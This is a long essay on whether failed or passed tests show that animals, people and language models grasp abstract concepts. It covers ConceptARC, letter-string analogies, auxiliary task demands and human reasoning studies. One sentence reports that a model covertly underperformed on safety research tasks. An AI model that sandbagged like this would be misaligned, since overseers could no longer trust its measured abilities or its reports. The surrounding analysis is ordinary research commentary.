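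Flemming, Thompson and Fagot (2013), in *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations*, used four shapes at a time, which allowed mixed samples for which the rules predict different choices. Eight baboons and eight people saw a sample and chose which of two arrays went with it, one with four identical shapes and one with four different shapes. The mixed sample AABB has an entropy of 1, halfway between the two choices, so someone matching by entropy should pick each equally often. AAAB has an entropy of 0.81, which is closer to the identical shapes, so it should go with them. Both species matched both kinds of mixture to the different shapes more often than chance, except when the odd shape in AAAB came first or last, where both were at chance. The baboons' pattern of choices was almost identical to the people's.

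Flemming and colleagues conclude that the baboons were judging sameness as a category, but their prediction assumes that equal steps in entropy look equally large. Hochmann, Tuerk and colleagues (2017), in *Children's representation of abstract relations in relational/array match-to-sample tasks*, expect the scale to be compressed, as it is for many perceived quantities, so that a little variety added to a uniform array is especially noticeable. AABB would then seem closer to "different" than to "same", and the result would be less decisive. The baboons had also succeeded earlier at a matching task with pairs, so they may have learned a different rule than animals that began with sixteen icons did.

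Children seem to go through a similar stage. Hochmann and colleagues found that three-year-olds could match arrays of sixteen items but not pairs, and that children matched pairs reliably only from about six. Some adults rely on variety too. In *Effects of number of items and visual display variability*, Castro, Young and Wasserman (2006) found large differences among college students, some of whom responded much as pigeons and baboons do.

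### Stated rules on ConceptARC

The animal researchers had to infer the rule from patterns of error, but a language model can also be asked to state its rule. When ConceptARC appeared in 2023, people did better on it than GPT-4 and the two best programs from a 2021 ARC competition, according to IndiaAI's *Humans outperform AI in a reasoning test*. By 2025 the best models had caught up, and Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC to find out how the models were getting their answers.

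The experimenters tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on all 480 test grids, with one attempt at each. The model had to return a grid and a rule describing the change in ordinary language. They varied whether the puzzle came as rows of digits or as an image, whether the model could write and run Python code, and, for o3, how much it reasoned. On text, o3 scored up to 77.1%, compared with 73% for people, while Gemini reached 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. Claude's score rises to 72.5% if stray brackets and similar formatting mistakes don't count as errors.

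The team then sorted the rules by hand. A rule counted as intended if it used the abstraction the puzzle's designers had in mind, as unintended if it fitted all the worked pairs in some other way, and as incorrect if it didn't fit them. One person classified each rule and a second reviewed the decision. When four people independently classified a sample of 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on about 85% of the rules on average, so the categories are reasonably clear but require some judgment.

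The table shows the results for the runs with medium reasoning effort and Python, for which Beger and colleagues classified all three models' rules.

| Model | Right grids, text | Share of those with an unintended or incorrect rule | Right grids, images | Intended rule stated, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27.2% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27.6% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 18.6% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

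People, who saw the puzzles as pictures, gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 7% of the grids they got right. o3 did so for 31.6% of its correct grids in its highest-scoring run, which was done without Python.

### A rule about colour codes

Gemini's rule for the top-and-bottom puzzle relied partly on the colour codes and gave the wrong grid. Claude also used the codes in another puzzle, where the solver has to return the colour of the middle cell in a row of coloured cells, but it produced the right grid. Its rule was to sort the digits that occur least often and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one.

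Suppose the row is green, yellow, light blue, which is 3 4 8 in the text version. Each digit occurs once and the second smallest is 4, so the rule returns 4, for yellow, which is in the middle. If we swap the first two cells, the row becomes 4 3 8. Green is now in the middle, but the rule still returns 4. The rule can also fail when the picture stays the same. If the designers had written yellow as 9, the original row would be 3 9 8, and the rule would return 8, for light blue.

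Beger and colleagues ran a similar test on a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". This change isn't supposed to matter to any of the puzzles. On the public evaluation puzzles of the original ARC, the model's score fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, it fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. Beger and colleagues suggest that training on ARC puzzles has overfitted models to the digits. But punctuation might also be harder for a model to process for unrelated reasons, so rules about digits may not explain the whole drop. GPT-5.2 also kept more than four-fifths of its score on the original ARC, so most of its success there can't have depended on the digits.

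Many of the unintended rules did not involve colour codes. In one of the puzzles about stacks of overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by its low density, the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This often works, because the shapes on top hide part of the bottom one. It would fail for a thin cross on top of a large solid square, because the cross fills less of its rectangle than the partly hidden square does. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, the worked pairs left only two plausible answers, a line along the top or a line down the right-hand side. o3's rule missed what decides between them, but such a rule will still be right about half the time.

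### The reverse result on images

When the puzzles came as images, the models often stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test grids but got only 29.2% right. Without Python, it got only 5.6% right, although Beger and colleagues' breakdown implies that it stated the intended rule for about 30%.

Much of the models' trouble seems to have been visual. They misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or matched colours to the wrong digits. The team found such errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Python probably helped because the models could use it to run image-processing software.

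On images, o3 also sometimes stated the intended rule but got the grid wrong. When it used Python, this happened in about 94 of its 340 wrong grids, while about 42 of its 140 correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. If the rules o3 stated are roughly the ones it used, its accuracy understates how often it found the abstraction on images and overstates it on text.

### How far to trust the stated rules

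A stated rule might not be the one that produced the answer. Hochmann and colleagues saw this possibility in people when they asked 98 adults to match arrays of sixteen symbols and then explain their last two choices. About a fifth of the explanations mentioned variety or mixture instead of sameness and difference. This proportion was almost the same whether or not people had sorted mixtures strictly by "all the same or not". Hochmann and colleagues conclude that people were describing a difference that fitted their choice, which was not necessarily the basis for it.

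Beger and colleagues checked whether each model's stated rule produced the grid the model gave. On text, it did in 98% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's. On images, it did in more than 90% of each model's answers. The check excludes rules that have nothing to do with the grids. It is less informative about right answers, because an unintended rule that gives the right grid gives the same grid as the intended rule. Claude could have picked the middle cell because it was in the middle but stated a different rule that selects the same cell, and the check would not have caught this.

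Wrong answers are better evidence of which rule o3 followed, because the intended rule would have produced a different grid. In the main text run, o3 got 117 grids wrong, and for about 61 of them it gave an unintended rule that fitted the worked pairs. Its rules and grids nearly always matched, so it probably followed the unintended rule, or something equivalent, in most of the 61. This makes it more plausible that o3 also followed such rules when its grid was right.

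The comparison with people is less certain than the figures for the models. For about 19% of the grids that people got right, their rule was missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding these cases raises the human share of unintended and incorrect rules only from 7% to 9%. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since people who write vague descriptions or skip the question have often understood the puzzle. The earlier study that collected these rules also collected none for the grids that people got wrong.

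People also saw the puzzles as coloured squares, while the models read them as digits, so people couldn't sort the squares by colour code. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits, but nobody has tested this. They reply that they are addressing a claim other researchers made about models based on these same text puzzles. That reply is fair for that claim, but it doesn't support the further conclusion that people are better than models at finding abstractions in the same material. The difference in format also makes it unsurprising that people's rules more often mentioned objects and shapes, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values.

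The image runs gave the models pictures too, and 30% of o3's right grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule. So working from digits may not be the whole explanation. But o3 could use Python to turn the images back into digits, and it misread many of them, so these runs are a poor substitute for giving people the digits.

The three models date from 2025, and the proportions may be quite different for current models. The results are better evidence that a model can score high even when a large share of its rules are unintended than of how often this happens now.

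### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

Beger and colleagues say they do not consider unintended rules incorrect, only different from the rules that humanlike abstraction would lead to. They have a good case, because a few worked pairs fit many different rules, just as a finite list of sums fits both addition and quus. A solver who finds any rule that fits has met every constraint the examples set.

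The unintended rules did much worse on the test grids, though. In o3's main text run, about 275 answers came with the intended rule, and 96% of those had the right grid, compared with only 55% of the roughly 137 answers that came with an unintended rule. But the designers made the right grids by applying the intended rule, so these figures show how often the two kinds of rule disagree, and the designers' choice decides which of them counts as right.

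Beger and colleagues had a reason for their choice. Among the assumptions behind ARC, they list a preference for simple combinations of basic ideas about objects, numbers and space. By that standard, "Take the middle colour" is a better guess than Claude's rule, and most people would make it without being told. But how simple a rule seems depends on the vocabulary available for stating it. Sorting a list of numbers takes a single command in Python, while finding the objects in a grid of digits takes a short program. A rule about digits is a fairly natural guess for a solver that receives only digits. It becomes a poor guess once the solver knows that the digits stand for colours, because whoever wrote the puzzle down could have numbered the colours in any order.

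Some of the unintended rules also come close to the concept. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to turn a magenta cell black if it touched a black region that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues classify this as using connections between neighbouring cells as a proxy for containment. But reaching the edge without crossing a boundary is close to what "outside" means, and a mathematician might well define it that way. The rule would still give sensible answers for shapes of many sizes and colours, unlike the rule about the second smallest digit, which fails if two cells swap places.

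The pigeon experiments raise the same question. Wasserman and Young, in *Mechanisms of same–different conceptualization*, hold that pigeons acquire a same-different concept by using entropy, which also underlies the concept in people. Fagot, Wasserman and Young, in *Discriminating the Relation Between Relations*, are more cautious and suggest that human concepts may involve additional processes, so entropy could be only part of the concept "same". That view seems easier to accept, because a bird that responds "same" to two different icons may have a good concept of variety but is wrong about a case that anyone with our concept of "same" would get right.

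An unintended rule is usually a mistake if the solver was supposed to work out what the designers meant, though an understandable one when the solver has only digits to go on. It isn't a mistake if the task was just to find a rule that fits the examples. Either way, Claude's correct grid isn't enough to show that Claude has the idea of a middle.

An unintended rule doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, either. Beger and colleagues gave each model 48 of the test grids three times, and the model's rule was classified the same way all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. Across all its text runs, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 412 of the 480 test grids. People gave about five rules per grid, and at least one of these was the intended rule for 476 grids. So on many puzzles o3 could find the intended rule but sometimes gave another one that also fitted the examples.

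## Failing the test while having the concept

Although o3 scored low on ConceptARC images, it had found the intended rules for many of the puzzles. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a system that fails a test of some competence must lack it. Concluding from o3's scores that it had missed those rules would be an example. The failure may instead come from an auxiliary factor, which affects the score but isn't part of the competence.

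Psychologists who study animals often face this problem. In the mirror test, an experimenter marks an animal's body and watches whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal that leaves the mark alone may not recognise itself, or it may recognise itself but not mind the mark.

### Demands, computation and interference

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models. The most familiar is a demand that the task makes beyond the competence it tests. Their example comes from Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank's *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). To test whether a model is sensitive to subject-verb agreement, we could show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better English. We could also compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences, without asking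 it anything. Hu and Frank found that models often did better when tested the second way. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that judging sentences on request is a separate ability from keeping track of grammar. Similarly, many people speak grammatically but aren't good at explaining which sentences are wrong.

However, a model could pass the easier test without any grasp of agreement, because "child has" is a far more common word pair than "child have". A tester who removes a demand therefore has to check that the change hasn't made a shortcut easier, for instance by using sentences like "Every child in the schools has studied", where the noun next to the verb is plural.

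A study can also place different demands on the people and the models it compares. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested both on sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The dogs that the cat near the trees watches are asleep", where each verb has to agree with a noun several words earlier. People did better than the models on the difficult cases. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Andrew Lampinen objected in 2023 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The models probably learned from the examples what the task was, since so few examples could hardly have taught them how English agreement works.

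The second kind of factor is a limit on computation. A model that has to answer at once can do only a fixed amount of processing, and some problems need more steps than that allows. Writing out intermediate steps helps. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can do extra processing without writing anything, by passing its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. In one test sentence, someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars has to buy larger jars because the "blank" were too big. Given this same sentence, the model favoured "jars" for the blank after a few passes and "glow sticks" after more.

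The third kind is interference, in which one mechanism in a network disrupts another. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where nine plus five makes two. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and later formed a general method. For a while it had both, and the memorised answers worsened its performance on new sums until further training removed them. A test during that period would have understated what the network had learned. This is the clearest of the examples, because the researchers could find the general method inside the network. It is also the furthest from everyday use, because the network only did modular addition.

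### Letter strings in two alphabets

Tests can make demands that are hard to notice because people meet them without effort. A dispute about letter-string analogies centres on this possibility. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles as a simple setting for studying how people find analogies. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

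Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have met similar puzzles in its training data. They wrote new ones with a reordered alphabet, which they printed above each puzzle:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

The table shows one puzzle in both alphabets. Each letter in the right-hand column has the same position in the new alphabet as its counterpart has in the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary alphabet | Reordered alphabet |
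|---|---|---|
| Example | f g h i → f g h j | b f z t → b f z n |
| To complete | u v w x → ? | p d i c → ? |
| Answer | u v w y | p d i s |

The rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In a harder version, the last letter moves two places in the alphabet, so the examples end in k and j, and the answers end in z and e. In other puzzles, the solver has to extend a sequence, change its first letter, delete a repeated letter, replace a wrong letter or sort the letters into order.

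On the harder version with the new alphabet, GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right for four of the six kinds of puzzle. Its performance held up on deleting and sorting, which don't require the solver to supply a new letter. The 121 students Hodel and West tested did about as well as with the ordinary alphabet, which ruled out the defence that people would find the new puzzles much harder too. The original study's first author had expected that they would when Hodel and West shared the puzzles before testing the students.

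Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a more systematic test in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, moving between two and twenty letters of the alphabet or replacing the letters with other symbols. Across all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People's scores stayed fairly steady as the alphabet became less familiar, while the models' scores fell. Lewis and Mitchell also asked the models which letter came before or after a given letter in each new alphabet. GPT-4 was right at least 93% of the time, so it could evidently follow the new order. They suggested that the models' earlier success might have come more from familiar sequences in the training data than from abstract analogy.

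### The counting reply

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new puzzles also test counting. To see whether the last letter has moved one place or two, a solver has to count positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. In their tests, GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles that used Hodel and West's alphabet. A version that could write and run code had scores statistically indistinguishable from people's, but when they told it not to run code, it solved only 22.5%. Step-by-step reasoning without code helped somewhat, but GPT-4 still did worse than people.

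Webb and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the same paper gives one example in full. GPT-4 wrote a few lines of Python to look up each letter's position, found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to position 17, and moved the last letter of the new string two places as well. The program looked up the positions and shifted the letter, but GPT-4 had to identify the shift as the rule. Results were similar with a second reordered alphabet that the team had made up for the purpose, so GPT-4 can't simply have reproduced published answers.

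Webb and colleagues also tested the supposed weakness by itself. They asked GPT-4 for the distance between two letters of the new alphabet, which were at most two places apart in either direction, and it was right only 10.8% of the time. This can be consistent with Lewis and Mitchell's finding that GPT-4 could nearly always name the next letter, because the tests differed. To name the next letter, a model only has to find the given letter in the list and copy what follows, whereas to give a distance it has to compare the positions of two letters. Webb and colleagues had also shuffled the whole alphabet, while many of Lewis and Mitchell's alphabets were mostly in the normal order.

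Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reject the reply. They argue that a solver only has to understand what "next" means in the alphabet on the page, which is what the new puzzles were meant to test. Solving the puzzle in the table doesn't require working out that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. They add that arithmetic on letter positions goes against the purpose of letter-string puzzles, which Hofstadter and Mitchell designed to be solved without it. Millière and Rathkopf partly side with Webb and colleagues, arguing that people may not number the letters but still have to keep track of how many steps to take, which is easy for someone who can glance back at the alphabet.

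Whether counting is an auxiliary factor depends on which concept is being tested. Webb and colleagues were interested in analogy, finding a relation in one case and applying it to another. GPT-4 could often do that once it had the letters' positions, so they have good evidence that counting had held it back. Lewis and Mitchell were also interested in whether the models had a general idea of "next". A solver that can name the letter after t, but can't tell whether n is one or two places after t, has an incomplete grasp of that idea.

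It is hard to tell whether one set of errors in the preprint shows that the model lacked the concept or that it failed for another reason. GPT-4 with code failed nine of the ten puzzles that involved extending a sequence by a letter two places further on. In those nine, it assumed the distance was one and never used code to check. Webb and colleagues attribute the errors to its trouble with counting. But it could have counted reliably with code, and noticing that the distance matters is arguably part of finding the rule.

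Counting also can't easily explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They used three-by-three tables of digits with a missing entry to fill in, for example a 6 to complete a row of sixes. When the gap was in the bottom right-hand corner, GPT-4 got 81% right, compared with 72% for people. When the gap could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 48% and people scored 77%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in a simple table, whichever of the nine positions it was in. Some other auxiliary factor might still be responsible. The instructions told the models to give only the answer, which left no room for working. Letting them work through the problem before answering would test this explanation.

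### What newer models do

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave each of five newer models 1,200 puzzles in a reordered alphabet. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the one-place puzzles and 97% of the two-place puzzles. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 solved 91% and 85%, while Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 solved only 59% and 30%. People in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues solved 51.5% of the two-place puzzles.

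So the best models can now solve puzzles with a reordered alphabet, but the results don't show why GPT-4 failed. GPT-5.4 may have an ability that GPT-4 lacked. Long and colleagues don't say whether the models could run code, and versions of these puzzles have been online since 2023, so they may have been in the training data. The amount of reasoning made a difference, as GPT-5.4 solved 89% of the one-place puzzles at its lowest effort setting.

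Some of the low scores may also include reasonable answers that were marked wrong. On two-place puzzles about replacing a wrong letter, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 3% and GLM-5.3 scored 7%. In Webb and colleagues' preprint, GPT-4 with code failed all ten puzzles of this type, but all ten answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example. Long and colleagues accepted only one answer to each puzzle, so their scores can't distinguish a solver that used another valid rule from one that had no rule.

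### Tuning only the input layers

Giving GPT-4 a way to run code left the model itself unchanged. In *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025) changed part of a model to test whether its failures came from how it took in the material. They used LLaMA2, a language model from Meta with seven billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Its input layer turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, and the layers after it, which form its core, process those lists.

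Without any changes, LLaMA2 scored at about chance on one abstract task and below it on another. On a written version of RAVEN, it chose the right answer 12.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. In ACRE, the solver learns which objects switch on a light. For example, if a brown cube switches it on, and so do a brown cube and a blue cylinder together, the effect of the cylinder alone is unknown. LLaMA2 got 26.4% right on ACRE, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

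Yun and colleagues then trained only the input layer on each task and left the core frozen. LLaMA2's scores on the written versions of RAVEN and ACRE became nearly perfect, about as high as when they adjusted the whole model. ARC scores stayed low, which they attribute to the complexity and length of the puzzles. They also attached a newly trained visual system to the frozen core. Given pictures of separate objects, the combined model answered about 93% of ACRE questions correctly on average. It did much worse on some parts of a word-learning task called MEWL, scoring 17% on the part about relations, below the 20% expected from guessing among the five options.

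These results count against the view that LLaMA2's core was useless for such tasks. Yun and colleagues compare the core to an older kind of AI program that applies logical rules to a database. The rules would still be abstract even if the program couldn't read a database in another format. They also borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a thermostat, whose mechanism is so abstract that, with different attachments, it could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Systems with richer senses are harder to move to a new setting in this way, but they can adapt to it. If we care about this adaptive kind of intelligence, a test that allows no adaptation may measure the wrong thing.

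The results are much weaker evidence that the model already had the concepts before its input layer was trained. As Yun and colleagues acknowledge, training that layer may do more than translate the material into a convenient format. LLaMA2 represents each piece of a word with 4,096 numbers, which leaves plenty of room for training to store hints about the task. The full training set for a RAVEN layout had 8,000 examples, whereas Lampinen's models needed only a few.

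Yun and colleagues also tested what carried over from one dataset to another. They trained the input layer on RAVEN puzzles with a single shape in each cell, then on more complicated layouts. After the first stage, training on 80 examples of a new layout worked about as well as training on 8,000 without that stage. But the first stage helped nearly as much when they shuffled its answers, which destroyed the logic of the puzzles but kept their vocabulary, so most of the benefit came from familiarity with the material. The fairest conclusion is that LLaMA2's original failures were weak evidence of what its core could support, and that its later successes don't show it had learned a rule it could apply to other datasets.

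### One model with two scores

The same uncertainty affects current results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026). Someone who knew only the first score might have concluded that the model lacked the concepts needed for the remaining environments.

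The higher score was achieved by the model together with its setup. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes a model from its harness, the surrounding code that writes its prompts, stores information and calls other programs. The two together may have an ability that the model alone lacks. The book compares stored records to a notebook, which some philosophers count as part of a person's thinking if the person relies on it consistently.

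Even on that view, what the harness supplies matters. If it keeps a record of earlier moves, it resembles the student's pen and paper, and the lower score probably understates the model's grasp of the environments. If it contains hints about the kinds of rule to expect, some of the credit for the higher score belongs to whoever wrote the hints. The two scores show that the setup matters a great deal, but not which of these descriptions is closer to the truth.

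A model may also perform below its ability without saying so, as OpenAI reported of GPT-6 Astra in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

### The case for taking failures seriously

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that people excuse failures far too readily. He discusses an experiment in which Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often couldn't infer that B is A. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't say who her son was. Marcus compares such failures to counterexamples in mathematics, such as 9, which disproves the claim that all odd numbers are prime even though 3, 5 and 7 fit it. He recalls that most people didn't believe him when he found in 1998 that neural networks had trouble generalising identity.

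*Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the failure about Tom Cruise's mother to how models store facts. Models easily reverse the fact when it is in the prompt, so they seem to understand how "mother" and "son" are related. But they can't use that understanding to search facts they learned in training. Similarly, many people who know what "before" means would struggle to recite the alphabet backwards.

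Marcus knows that models succeed when the fact is in the prompt, but he counts this against them because he thinks a system that has an abstraction should be able to use it wherever it applies, without special help from the person asking. He also rejects the comparison with human lapses of memory, arguing that nobody would accept a calculator that got harder multiplications wrong just because people do. This is a good reason not to rely on such a model, but a weaker reason to deny that it has the concept, because a calculator is meant to be accurate, whereas having a concept is compatible with some mistakes.

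His comparison with mathematics has a similar limit. A single counterexample refutes the claim that a model always applies a concept correctly, but few people would claim that of anyone. Still, the failure shows that the model's grasp of the relation is narrower than its answers to prompted questions suggest.

Mitchell would give failures more weight because she thinks the core of understanding is "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation", as she says in Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*. On this account, unreliability in new situations is itself a lack of understanding, whatever causes it, so auxiliary factors could excuse very little. That seems too strict if it covers every cause, since a student who panics in an unfamiliar exam hall hasn't stopped understanding the subject.

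### When the explanation becomes an excuse

Marcus's worry is serious, because someone determined to defend a model can always suggest another auxiliary factor. If the model fails with code, they can say the prompt may have been confusing, and if it fails with a clearer prompt, they can say it may have needed more time. No result could then refute the claim that the model is competent "under ideal conditions", since any failure would be taken to show that the conditions weren't ideal.

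The counting reply avoids this better than most. It relies on a particular weakness, which Webb and colleagues measured separately from the analogies. They also removed the weakness by letting GPT-4 use code, and the scores rose. When they took the code away again, the scores fell. Each of these results could have counted against the explanation, for example if GPT-4 had measured distances perfectly or had still failed with code.

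The explanation also has to fit the pattern of failures. Trouble with counting should matter most in puzzles that require exact positions, and GPT-3's better results on deleting repeated letters fit this. But it shouldn't matter when a gap moves to another cell of a table, so counting doesn't explain the results there.

A factor proposed to explain a model's failure must also be separate from the concept. Suppose a model fails puzzles about "inside", and its defender says that it has trouble telling whether one shape encloses another. That may be true, but this ability is most of what the puzzles were testing. An experimenter might raise the model's score by marking the enclosed shapes, but the marks would tell the model what it was supposed to work out. A much better defence would be that the model has trouble reading the colours, which the experimenter could check by asking the model to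 name them.

A defender of the model should ideally say in advance which change will restore performance and what result would count against the explanation. GLM-5.3's 30% on the two-place puzzles would be a good test case. GLM-5.3 may have the same trouble with counting that GPT-4 had, and a tester could check by asking it for the distances between letters and then giving it a way to look up their positions. Until someone does this, trouble with counting is only a plausible guess about why GLM-5.3 scored low, and the score remains some evidence that it can't reliably apply the rule.

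## Should people and models be held to the same standard?

People solved only about half of Webb and colleagues' two-place letter puzzles, but nobody doubts that adults understand "next". When a model gets a similar score, many people do doubt it. Anyone who finds this unfair can argue as follows:

1. We credit people with a concept when they pass a test of it.
2. Like evidence deserves a like verdict.
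3. The model has passed the same test.
4. So we should credit the model with the concept.

This argument from equal treatment also applies to failure. We don't deny that people have a concept when they fail an abstract task, so we shouldn't deny that a model has it when it fails the same task.

Both versions appeal to consistency, but consistency alone doesn't settle which verdict to change. If people and models do equally badly on a test of logic, we could treat them alike by excusing both or by concluding that neither has fully grasped the logic. So it matters how people do on such tests and why we excuse them when they fail.

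### Wason's cards and Luria's farmers

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a task with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The participant has to say which cards to turn over to check it. The answer is D and 7. A D with some other number on the back would break the rule, and so would a 7 with a D on the back. Turning over the 3 is pointless, because the rule allows any letter to go with a 3.

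Fewer than one in ten of Wason's participants got this right. Most chose D, but they were much more likely to add the 3 than the 7. Even mathematics students and academic mathematicians score below 50% on arbitrary rules like this one, according to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024).

A different story makes the task much easier. Suppose each card stands for a person in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Many more people now see that they have to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same, with the 16 in place of the 7.

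People may understand "if" but fail to show it with the arbitrary cards. The logician Johan van Benthem recalls a psychologist who had never met a participant who didn't understand the solution once someone explained it. Some researchers also argue that people don't read "if" as a logic textbook does, in which case they may be answering a slightly different question. But people could also succeed in the bar version without much logic, since anyone familiar with age limits knows whom to ask for identification. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that people have a specialised mechanism for detecting those who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. If they are right, the drinking version is good evidence that people can spot cheats, but weaker evidence that they have a general grasp of "if".

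Schooling seems to matter too. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria put simple reasoning problems to unschooled farmers in Central Asia. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander retells some of the interviews at second hand in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. Luria told one Uzbek farmer that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. When Luria asked what colour the bears there were, the farmer said he knew only black bears and didn't discuss things he hadn't seen. In another problem, there were no camels in Germany, and the city of B was in Germany. The farmer thought a large city ought to have camels. When Luria pressed him, he suggested that B might be a village with no room for them.

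Most people who have been to school would find these problems easy. The farmer who wouldn't discuss the bears did add that if a man of 60 or 80 had seen a white bear there and told him about it, the man could be believed, which is a sensible conditional about when to trust other people. He seems to have been able to reason but unwilling to start from a stranger's premises. The farmer who was asked about camels also reasoned, but from what he knew about towns instead of what Luria had told him.

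Another exchange is harder to interpret. One farmer accepted "animal" as a word for both a chicken and a dog, but another, asked about a fish and a crow, said that neither was an animal and pointed out that a crow can eat a fish. The second answer may reflect a narrower concept than Luria's, or just a narrower meaning for the word he used.

### A five-year-old and GPT-3

Alexander told these stories in a June 2022 argument with Gary Marcus, who had taken the mistakes of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on simple questions as evidence that they had no model of the world. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* reprints some of Marcus's questions. One was how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another, and GPT-2 answered five. Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old girl, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He argued that five-year-olds have all the parts of an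 adult brain and reason the way adults do, only worse. He then asked whether this girl had a model of the world.

The comparison includes only one child, so it can't show that GPT-3 was about as good as five-year-olds in general. Alexander doesn't say how many questions there were, and even with thirty, the gap would be only three answers. But he doesn't need a precise comparison. If a normal child with a model of the world gets a quarter of the questions wrong, then having such a model doesn't guarantee a perfect score.

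This leaves open whether GPT-3 had a model of the world, since it may have made its mistakes for different reasons than the child did. One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that a five-year-old who is told what she did wrong will then get the question right, while GPT-3 will repeat the mistake. Another replied that GPT-3 might well succeed if the correction were in the prompt. Someone then tried this with a story about buying a boy a top, and GPT-3 still took the top to be clothing after reading that it was a toy. This was one informal trial of a model now long out of date, but responses to correction are a useful kind of evidence. Two learners with the same score can respond very differently to correction, and we usually see how children respond.

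In his reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus says that he called the failures evidence, not proof. He also thinks Luria's interviews are beside the point, because the aim isn't to imitate people exactly. People are bad at arithmetic, he says, but building a machine that makes arithmetic errors shouldn't count as success in AI. This is a fair point about what we should want from a machine, but it doesn't answer Alexander's question, because a machine could have a concept and still be too unreliable to be useful. Marcus is also cautious about his own tests. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he writes that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis could try only about 150 examples on GPT-3, which gave them "a pretty good hunch" at best.

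Alexander later turned the mirror argument into a comic dialogue, Astral Codex Ten's *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?*. In it Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition, tells God that humans don't truly understand mathematics. They can solve problems like those they met at school, but a new problem that needs the same method leaves them hopelessly confused. God blames their architecture, because they can hold only about seven pieces of information in mind without a scratchpad. Iblis's conclusion is absurd, but he reaches it by arguments that many people accept about models. The dialogue is a good objection to treating a few failures as decisive. It is a weaker objection to weighing those failures together with everything else we know, because we know a great deal about people that Iblis ignores.

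### When familiar content helps

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested more systematically whether people and models fail in similar ways. Psychologists had long known that people reason better about familiar or believable things, a pattern called a content effect. The researchers wrote new problems, because the classic ones are widely available online, and gave them to several language models and, in two rounds, to 985 people.

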